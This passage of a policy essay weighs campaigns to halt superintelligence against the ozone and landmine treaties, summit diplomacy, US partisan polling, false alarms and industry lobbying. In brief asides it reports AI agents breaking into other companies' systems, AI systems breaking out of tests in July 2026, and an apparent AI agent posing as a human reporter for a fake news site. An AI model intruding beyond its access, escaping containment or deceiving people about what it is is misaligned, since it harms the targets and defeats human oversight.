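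The Montreal Protocol put economic pressure on hesitant countries to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop buying goods from them that contained CFCs. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their new equipment. China and India didn't join until that money was offered.

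| What helped the ozone treaty | Whether AI has it |
|---|---|
| A mechanism scientists could test | Partly: researchers can test today's models, but can't measure the chance of extinction |
| Visible damage | Some: AI agents have broken into other companies' systems |
| Cheap substitutes | Partly: existing AI could provide some of the benefits, but not everything people hope to get from superintelligence |
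| Support from major producers | Partly: the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow down, but AI is their main business |
| A country gains even if it acts alone | Doubtful, since a rival could build superintelligence anyway |
| Trade penalties for staying out | Possible, through computer chips |

Restricting chip sales is AI's closest equivalent to the CFC trade rules. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. A group of governments could refuse to supply countries that stayed outside a treaty. But the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022 without any treaty, and China has responded by building its own. The restriction is a weak threat because it is already in place, so an offer to lift it might work better, as the ozone fund did.

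The fourth row of the table matters just as much. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but a ban on more powerful models would threaten much of what investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for. The companies' leaders may therefore withdraw their support if there is a serious attempt to write one.

The ozone treaty also weakens the argument that an international agreement needs a worldwide public consensus first. Twenty-four governments signed the Montreal Protocol, although consumer pressure was strong in the United States and a few other countries and weak in most of the rest.

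### The landmine treaty

Campaigners against anti-personnel mines didn't have to win over a company like DuPont, but most of the world's armies used the mines. In 1992 six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They had doctors who had treated victims, photographs of children who had lost legs, and a demand short enough to fit on a placard. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola, followed by television cameras.

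Official negotiations had already failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines. They took place under a UN convention on inhumane weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any large military power could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a complete ban to write their own treaty and return to Ottawa to sign it within about a year. 122 countries signed it in December 1997.

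The United States had asked for an exception for Korea and stayed out when it didn't get one. Russia and China never joined. The treaty still did much good. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties from mines and similar devices fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. The United States also largely stopped using the mines it bans, which suggests that the treaty or the campaign had some influence even on a country that refused to sign.

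That influence weakened once governments felt threatened. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to send some to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

A treaty that leaves out the great powers would also protect people much less from superintelligence. Every country that gives up landmines makes some fields safer, whatever Russia does. With superintelligence, only the countries able to build it affect the risk. Suppose *n* countries are trying, and each has an independent chance *p* of causing a global catastrophe:

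total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If three countries each have an independent 10% chance of building superintelligence, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. If one of them stops, the risk falls to 19%. If all three continue, it stays at 27% even if 120 countries that could never have built superintelligence sign a ban. Those signatories could still reduce the risk by shaming the three or cutting off their supplies.

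### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Several people from the landmine campaign later campaigned against weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. In 2017 supporters released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill students. It drew millions of views.

In a 2018 Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of people across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities opposed them even in the countries that mattered most, including 52% in the United States, 59% in Russia and 60% in China. This is about as close to cross-border agreement as any campaign on military technology has come, but it didn't produce a treaty.

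Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN convention that failed to ban landmines, which still requires consensus. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026. The General Assembly has since passed resolutions in favour of faster progress. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for one in committee and five voted against, including the United States and Russia.

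The target was out of reach well before the end of 2026. The negotiators' mandate was to draft "elements" of an agreement and report to a review conference that November. Even if they had agreed on every element, governments would still have had to turn them into a treaty and ratify it. Supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside the UN convention, as Axworthy did, but the countries developing the most advanced weapons would probably ignore it.

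The war in Ukraine has also made a ban on autonomous weapons harder. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can find its own target still works when the link fails. Campaigners had hoped to ban these weapons before armies came to depend on them. Campaigners against superintelligence hope to do the same with a technology that is worth far more to its owners.

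### The AI summits and the UN panel

Governments have signed several joint statements on AI. The table shows how the two most important countries responded to the main text at each summit.

| Summit | Main subject of the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from the most capable AI, including "catastrophic" harm | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Identifying when risks become severe | Signed | Did not sign |
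| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits more widely | Signed | Signed |

Britain, which had hosted the first summit, also refused to sign in Paris, partly because the text included too little on national security. By New Delhi, the signatories had grown from 28 countries and the European Union to more than 80 countries and organisations, but the main subject had shifted from catastrophe to access and economic growth. Governments found it easier to agree as the texts required them to agree on less, and none of the four texts is binding.

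The priorities of poorer countries help explain the change. Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many Asian governments present AI first as a tool for economic development. She said these governments don't necessarily dismiss catastrophic risks, but may give them lower priority in their policies.

The United Nations has tried to give governments a shared source of evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a yearly dialogue among governments. The following February it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. American officials called the panel an overreach and said they rejected global governance of AI.

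The panel will assess research without recommending policies, much like the International AI Safety Report, and it can't consider military uses. It could still be useful. Before the Montreal talks, an international scientific assessment of ozone gave rival governments a common set of figures to argue over. But that assessment dealt with a measurable physical quantity, and American scientists helped lead it.

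### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and neither side could check that the other kept it, but both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

The 2026 talks have covered more topics but produced less in writing. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. In November Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

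Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. It may exist, but so far only the US side has claimed it.

An incident channel could matter more than the grander statements. If an AI agent based in one country broke into computers in the other, officials would need a quick way to explain that it wasn't a deliberate attack. The Soviet Union and the United States set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, while they were still building more weapons. Nothing announced so far limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

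### Whether a few governments would be enough

Nearly all the companies that build the most advanced AI are in the United States and China. If those two governments agreed to stop at some level of capability and could check each other's compliance, the agreement would not depend on public opinion in most of the world. The Partial Test Ban Treaty worked roughly this way, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it themselves in 1963. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but the number of such tests fell sharply.

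With AI, a deal like that would be harder to accept. A few French and Chinese tests added some fallout, whereas a single country that built superintelligence after the others had stopped might undo the agreement. As training gets cheaper, more countries and companies will be able to try. An agreement between two countries could therefore work for some years, but they would have to use that time to bring in everyone else who could build superintelligence, perhaps by controlling chips.

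Even then, they would not need agreement from every public on Earth. Nigerian voters' optimism about AI is an obstacle to a treaty only if someone in Nigeria can build superintelligence or the government supplies someone who can. Trying to alarm people everywhere would be expensive and might do little good. Even the simple message that climate scientists agree had only slight effects on belief when researchers tested it in 27 countries.

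An agreement would depend much more on public opinion in the United States than in China. Xi could order Chinese companies to stop and keep the order in place for as long as he held power. An American president could make an agreement with him without the Senate, but the next president could abandon it. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump left it three years later. Chinese leaders would have reason to expect the same of an AI agreement unless voters in both American parties wanted it to last.

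## Whether campaigns divide the public or speed up the danger

Americans' political alignment had no significant effect on their overall concern about AI in October 2025, according to Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological studies online. Campaigners need support from both parties, but a campaign can make an issue partisan. It might also harden the views of people it fails to persuade, encourage governments to build AI faster, or raise an alarm that later looks false.

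### How climate change became a party issue

In 1997 just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. Scientists had become more certain in the meantime, so the evidence can't explain why Republicans became less sure.

Many political scientists explain the split by elite cues, meaning that people take their opinions from party leaders and other figures they trust. Few voters can check a climate model, but most know which politicians they trust. In *Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly measure of public concern. They reported that concern rose and fell mainly with what politicians said and did and with the state of the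 economy, and that extreme weather had no clear effect.

People also react against politicians they dislike. *Party Cues in the News* (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, analysed years of news coverage and found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories more often than Republican ones, and that Republican scepticism tended to rise after Democrats appeared. Other researchers give more weight to organised denial, the paid effort to spread doubt about the science. The two explanations are compatible, since voters who distrust a politician still need a reason to reject what the politician says, and organised denial can supply it.

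Al Gore is the obvious person to suspect of dividing Americans over climate change. In the autumn of 1997, he was vice-president and the best-known voice in a White House campaign for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Jon Krosnick and two colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that overall opinion hardly changed, but Democrats and Republicans moved further apart.

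Gore's later fame is harder to blame for the partisan divide. In 2008, after Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and his Nobel Peace Prize, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, still proposed a cap on emissions. Gore's organisation also paid for an advert in which Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, called for action on climate change. Gingrich later called the advert the dumbest thing he had done in years, so agreeing with Gore evidently became more politically damaging for Republicans over time.

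### Where the American parties stand on AI

Opinion on AI may be going the same way. In YouGov's polls on AI ending humanity, liberals went from slightly less concerned than conservatives in 2023 to 17 points more concerned in September 2026. Nearly all the change came from liberals, so these figures aren't evidence that three years of warnings alienated conservatives.

Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions on a broader question. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 46% in 2023 to 56%, while the share of Republicans fell from 59% to 49%. The national figure was 52% in both years, so it does not show these shifts. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose 18 points, and conservative Republicans,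 among whom it fell 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly moved.

Politico's September poll weakens the idea that left and right agree about the danger of AI and disagree only about what to do. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) stresses how closely the two sides agree, and 17% of each did think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But adding up the answers shows that 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk. On pausing development, the figures were 58% and 44%. The gap was 11 points on the danger and 14 on the remedy, and chance could easily explain the three-point difference between them.

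Politico's narrow gap and YouGov's wide one can both be accurate. YouGov compared liberals with conservatives, while Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote, which puts many moderates on each side. The questions also differ. Someone can believe a risk exists without feeling concerned about it, and people asked about a pause also have to weigh its drawbacks. For many Trump voters, those drawbacks include losing the lead over China, according to Politico's summary in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

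Three more polls from that autumn help show when the parties divide. One is *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters. The others are an Economist poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and an ABC News and Washington Post poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

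| What people said | Source | When (2026) | Democrats or left | Republicans or right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center | June | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | The Blaze | September | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Pause development | The Blaze | September | 58% | 44% | 14 |
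| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | October | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| The risks are very serious | YouGov | September | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Republicans mostly accept that AI needs care, but they are less likely to describe the danger in the strongest terms. This difference may be recent, because the voters most worried about an AI takeover were on the right in a poll from the end of February 2026. In that poll, Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 52% of all voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 61% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement and 63% of very conservative voters.

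It is hard to say how far campaigners caused the split. The Washington Times (2026) reports that views of AI companies were about the same in both parties in 2024 and have since diverged, and notes that an administration keen on AI took office in the meantime. Democrats may have soured on AI partly because Trump embraced it.

### What Trump's statements might do

Trump hardly mentioned AI in the 2024 campaign. He did tell the YouTuber Logan Paul that "we have to be very careful with it", but added that America had to stay ahead of China (Smith, 2025, *Trump is betting his presidency on AI*).

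Trump's statements on AI risk since September 2026 have been mixed. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" but also said "we can put guardrails", WVIA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. The next day, 14 September, he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He blamed "Radical Left" Democrats for it.

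The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working with the party. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements". Reports differ on what he then rejected. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as rejecting "robust regulation", while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist rules could still sign an American law.

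Trump's endorsement can sway his voters. In a randomised experiment by Politico and Public First, the typical Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill he endorsed. His opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to oppose him, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. If people respond to Trump on AI as they do on taxes, the hoax posts should have widened the gap between the parties by making Republicans less worried and Democrats more worried. The widest party gaps in the table come from polls taken after the posts. But the poll on safety and innovation, taken on 15 and 16 September, found a gap of only seven points, and nobody asked the same question just before and just after the posts.

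Republicans have also been hearing the opposite from people they trust. Mike Rogers, whom Trump had endorsed for the Senate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI". Florida's Ron DeSantis tried to regulate AI against the White House's wishes, and Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, went on tour against data centres. The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026) adds that some activists tried to make the danger personal by telling Trump that an advanced AI could wipe out his bank accounts. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his presidency but 42% weren't sure whether they approved of his handling of AI, so many evidently hadn't taken his side yet.

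The greater risk of dividing the public may now come from the Democrats. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, report that the party is using anxiety about AI to rally voters for the next presidential race. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate, a Democratic nominee who campaigned mainly on the dangers of AI could create more Republican sceptics than any industry advert. James Miller, a conservative economist at Smith College, has urged fellow conservatives not to let Washington elites decide their views on AI, according to WXXI News' *The dangers of AI partisanship* (2026).

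Campaigners have some influence over whether an issue divides the public. *How new issues become polarized*, a study based on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, suggests that a new issue can split the parties when they define the problem differently, prefer different policy tools or see different groups taking part. There are signs that the parties already define the problem of AI differently. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about two-thirds of Democrats are highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans, but around 60% in both parties want limits on new data centres. A campaign against data centres should therefore divide people less if it focuses on water and electricity bills rather than carbon emissions.

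### Whether warnings harden the people who reject them

Polarisation depends largely on who is speaking. A separate worry is that evidence makes opponents hold their views more strongly, whoever presents it. Psychologists call this the backfire effect, and Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010) made it famous.

In one experiment, students read mock news stories that suggested Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion in 2003. Some versions included a correction that the official American search had found no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction believed Iraq had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who saw one. A correction to the claim that George W. Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue had a similar effect on conservatives.

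If this were common, explaining the case for AI danger to sceptics would be worse than saying nothing. But the first experiment had only 130 participants, few of them conservative, and Nyhan and Reifler did not find the Iraq result among conservatives as a whole in their second study.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues chosen because they divided people along party lines. On average, people who saw a correction moved towards the facts, even when the facts were embarrassing for their own side. In an early round, Wood and Porter reproduced the backfire on Iraqi weapons, but it disappeared when they asked a simpler question. The original question combined several claims in one long sentence, so some people may have been agreeing with only part of it.

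The four researchers later worked together to test a correction of a claim Trump made about crime in 2016. His supporters accepted the correction and liked him as much as before. Nyhan now thinks that the backfire effect is rare, and that false beliefs last because corrections wear off while politicians keep repeating the original claims.

Wood and Porter tested facts that people could look up, such as crime figures, whereas the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is a forecast on which experts disagree. A sceptic can reject that forecast without denying any fact. The readers who became more divided after reading a balanced account of nanotechnology were also judging uncertain risks. So campaigners probably needn't fear telling sceptics what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but they have less reason to expect agreement on what it means.

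### Warnings that speed up the technology

A warning about superintelligence claims that the technology would be immensely powerful and that nobody could control it. Listeners who believe both claims have a reason to stop, but those who believe only the first have a reason to build it before anyone else does.

In the summer of 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, fearing that Germany might make an atomic bomb, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. The letter said that an extremely powerful new kind of bomb was conceivable, and asked for faster research. This warning led the American government to begin its own work on the bomb that October, when Roosevelt set up a committee that soon had $6,000 for experiments.

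Historians can only infer how much sooner the bomb arrived because of the letter. The committee moved slowly, and the American effort sped up only in 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. The United States might well have built one without the letter. Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that.

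Technical news seems to have spurred the Germans more than any warning did. In April 1939 a French team published evidence that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, although Szilard had begged physicists to keep such results secret. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army that a new explosive might be possible. By that analogy, the release of ChatGPT would have done more to start a race than an open letter could.

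Warnings about AI, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, influenced the founding of OpenAI, and the evidence for this is unusually direct. In a May 2015 email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate artificial general intelligence and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky is one of Altman's harshest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but it is consistent with the 2015 email.

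Altman's motives don't show that AI arrived any earlier. In 2017 Google's researchers published the design ChatGPT depends on, for their own reasons, and another company might have built a popular chatbot a year or two later. OpenAI probably still sped up AI development, since Google hurried out a rival to ChatGPT within months. But the warnings that moved Altman and Musk came through books, conferences and private conversations, so they are at least as much evidence against quietly persuading powerful people as against campaigning to the public.

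The claim that public writing encouraged a national race also rests partly on record and partly on guesswork. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his long essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence might be only years away and that America must get there before China. That November a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The essay may have influenced the recommendation, but the commission's job was to look for threats from China, and it might have recommended the same thing anyway.

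Trump's own growing interest in AI seems to have had little to do with warnings. An administration official told Smith that the president became more interested when he saw how much money AI companies could raise and spend. Trump replied to the warnings of September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said emergency regulation would cause the US to lose the race to China. Both were defending an existing policy. The executives who heard the same warnings said they wanted to slow down.

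Most American voters haven't concluded that their country should race either. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a poll from December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Jordan Schachtel, who advises a group that promotes Trump's AI policy, told The Irish Times that a Chinese "Sputnik moment" would change voters' minds. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, frightened Americans did demand a bigger space programme. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, and only 12% thought the United States was. People who already think they are behind, and who have learned from campaigners how powerful AI could become, might react to a Chinese breakthrough as Americans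 did to the Soviet satellite.

### Alarms that look false afterwards

The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue* reports that in his posts on 14 September, Trump compared the fear of AI to what he called the "Global Warming Scam", in which everyone was supposed to die of heat, and asked "What happened?" Few climate scientists ever predicted such an outcome, but the remark shows how an opponent can use one alarm, or a caricature of it, to discredit a later one.

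The Year 2000 computer bug is the usual example of a false alarm. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and aircraft could fail. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion or more on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

Many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. Programmers replied that little went wrong because they had fixed it. A quiet outcome can't settle this where people prepared well. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the bug was serious or trivial. If it was trivial, nothing would go wrong. If it was serious, repairs would still have kept things quiet nine times in ten. After a quiet New Year, the chance that it was serious is:

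0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

That is barely lower than before. If nobody had made repairs, and a serious bug would then have caused little visible trouble only one time in ten, the same calculation gives 9%. The useful evidence therefore comes from places that did little, and some of it favours the sceptics. Italy and Russia started late and spent much less than the United States, yet had few serious failures. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the spending had been unnecessary. Defenders of the spending answer that these countries relied less on computers and could use repairs that American suppliers had already made.

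Some of the missed errors were serious. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong result in a test for Down's syndrome. The danger was probably real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggested.

Tornadoes make it easier to study whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American regions in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They expected a tornado to kill between 12% and 29% more people where recent false alarms were one standard deviation more common, apparently because residents had learned to ignore warnings.

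AI has already had an alarm of this kind. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might use it to produce disinformation. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have brought up the episode ever since. They could come to cite Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade in the same way. If governments ban superintelligence and everyone is alive in 2031, the ban may have worked, but opponents will say there was never any danger. They will have a much better argument if companies keep building without restrictions and nothing terrible happens.

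Campaigners can lower this risk by avoiding dates and by predicting smaller things that people can check. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI systems might break out of tests, and in July 2026 some did. A record of correct predictions like this would give the public a reason to trust their larger warning. This approach would also make a campaign slower and duller, since a forecast like "within ten years, or possibly never" makes a poor slogan.

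### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate but hurting nobody. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors said he was carrying a document about AI causing human extinction. He had posted in an online chat group run by PauseAI, which condemned the attack and said he had no role in the organisation.

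Some people in the technology industry blamed the movement's language, and their argument has some force. A person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that violence is justified, and a campaign that reaches tens of millions of people will reach some who are unstable. Critics also point out that Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. He was describing how states would enforce a treaty, and he opposes private violence, but a hostile reader can easily leave that out.

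Campaigners reply that nearly every large movement has attracted someone violent, and that nobody can discuss a deadly danger honestly without mentioning death. They can add that violence wouldn't work, because OpenAI would carry on without Altman.

Violence can cost a movement support. *Agenda Seeding* (2020), by the political scientist Omar Wasow, compared American counties near civil rights protests in the 1960s. Counties near peaceful protests tended to vote more for the Democrats, who by then were the party of civil rights, while violent protests pushed white voters towards the Republicans. But Wasow studied repeated unrest in many cities, which is much larger in scale than one man's attack with a petrol bomb. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives barely changed between March and September, so the attack doesn't seem to have improved people's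 view of AI. No poll shows whether it made them trust the campaigners less.

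## Who ends up steering such campaigns

A peaceful campaign with support from both parties can still end up serving a company, a donor or a politician. Donors can steer a campaign without giving orders, because its staff learn which projects donors will fund. People who depend on access also have a reason to criticise gently, such as a researcher who needs a company's models for an experiment or an adviser who hopes to be invited back to the White House. Opponents can take over a campaign's language, as Ronald Reagan did when he presented a missile shield as the answer to the fear of nuclear war. Campaigners can also win a rule that benefits the companies they meant to restrain.

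In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how groups with different motives can support the same regulation. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public and take the bootleggers' support in private, without the two groups ever having to meet.

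In AI, the likeliest bootlegger is a company big enough not to notice what a rule costs. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year in audits and paperwork:

burden = cost of complying ÷ revenue

If complying with the law cost $10 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. The law could be sensible and still protect the large company from competition by the small one.

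This happened with cigarettes in 2009, when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. The law had the support of both the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and Philip Morris, which sold about half the country's cigarettes. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. The health campaigners accepted this because they wanted a regulator. A company's support for a rule is a reason to read the rule closely, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

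### How tobacco and oil companies kept doubt alive

In December 1953, after experiments showed that cigarette tar gave mice tumours, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. In January they placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers and promised to pay for research into smoking and health. The research body they set up gave grants to scientists at respected universities for more than 40 years. Much of the work was sound, but a lot of it concerned other causes of disease. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and the research let the companies keep saying that nobody yet knew enough about whether smoking caused disease.

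Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) later compared 106 review articles on whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 94% concluded that it wasn't, compared with 13% of the others. The companies may have found scientists who already agreed with them rather than changed anyone's mind, but a reader who didn't know about the ties would have been misled either way.

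The tobacco industry also used front groups. In 1993 a public relations firm working for Philip Morris launched The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The coalition recruited members with other complaints against regulators so that tobacco wouldn't stand out, and later attacked climate science.

Oil, coal and car companies had a front group, the Global Climate Coalition, from 1989 to 2002. Its technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied", but the coalition kept stressing uncertainty in public. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) found that about 80% of ExxonMobil's internal documents that took a position on human-caused climate change acknowledged it, compared with 12% of its newspaper advertorials. ExxonMobil rejected the study, and a consultant it hired criticised how Supran and Oreskes had classified the documents.

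Neither industry could prevent agreement for good. About four in ten Americans told Gallup in 1954 that smoking caused lung cancer, and about seven in ten said so by the end of the 1960s. But the delay of 15 years was worth a great deal to tobacco companies because they kept selling cigarettes during that time.

The comparison with AI is limited because tobacco companies paid to hide a scientific agreement that already existed, whereas AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction. The heads of several AI companies have also raised the alarm themselves, which no tobacco executive did. An AI company that wanted to avoid regulation would have little need to manufacture doubt about superintelligence, because it could change the subject instead.

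### The industry's influencers

The AI industry's largest political fund is Leading the Future, the super PAC that spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterms. It has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments from AI executives and investors, according to *The Influence Machine*. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (October 2025) reported that the fund was launching an offshoot, Build American AI, to run ads for federal regulation in place of state laws. A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but a non-profit like Build American AI generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly.

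In the spring of 2026 a marketing agency called SM4, acting for Build American AI, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video. Taylor Lorenz of WIRED found out because the agency invited her to take part. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, quotes her report at length. The first influencers were mostly women who posted about family life and had left-leaning audiences. One sample script had them warn that if China won the AI race it could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs.

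Two mothers posted videos in favour of American AI and labelled them as adverts, but didn't name the advertiser. One had 412,000 Instagram followers. Other creators declined the work because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China or with turning lifestyle posts into political messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

A Republican operative answered WIRED's questions on behalf of Build American AI. People who share the group's aims argue that competition with China is real and that America has to invest heavily to keep its lead. They can also point out that safety groups pay creators too. The fair complaint is that viewers who heard a mother talk about her children's data had no way of knowing that a fund backed by AI executives had suggested the subject.

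The sample script warned viewers of a different danger, one that calls for building AI faster, without disputing that AI is dangerous. At $5,000 each, about 280 videos would cost 1% of what Leading the Future has raised. Nobody has published a test of whether the videos changed any opinions.

### Acutus

In February 2026 PauseAI received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen, who was writing about "anti-AI radicalism" for a news site, The Wire by Acutus. Chen also later emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) that Chen was probably an AI agent.

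The site had published 94 articles in under four months, all without bylines. A program that detects AI-written text classed 69% of them as entirely AI-generated and three as human work. The site's code, which anyone could read in a browser, included a button for generating a story draft and instructions for an "AI interviewer". The operators had published 42 of the articles even though the site's automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

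That is good evidence that Acutus was a fake newsroom, but the evidence about who paid for it is much weaker. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future. Johnston infers that the super PAC may have been using Acutus, but he doesn't show that either it or OpenAI paid for the site.

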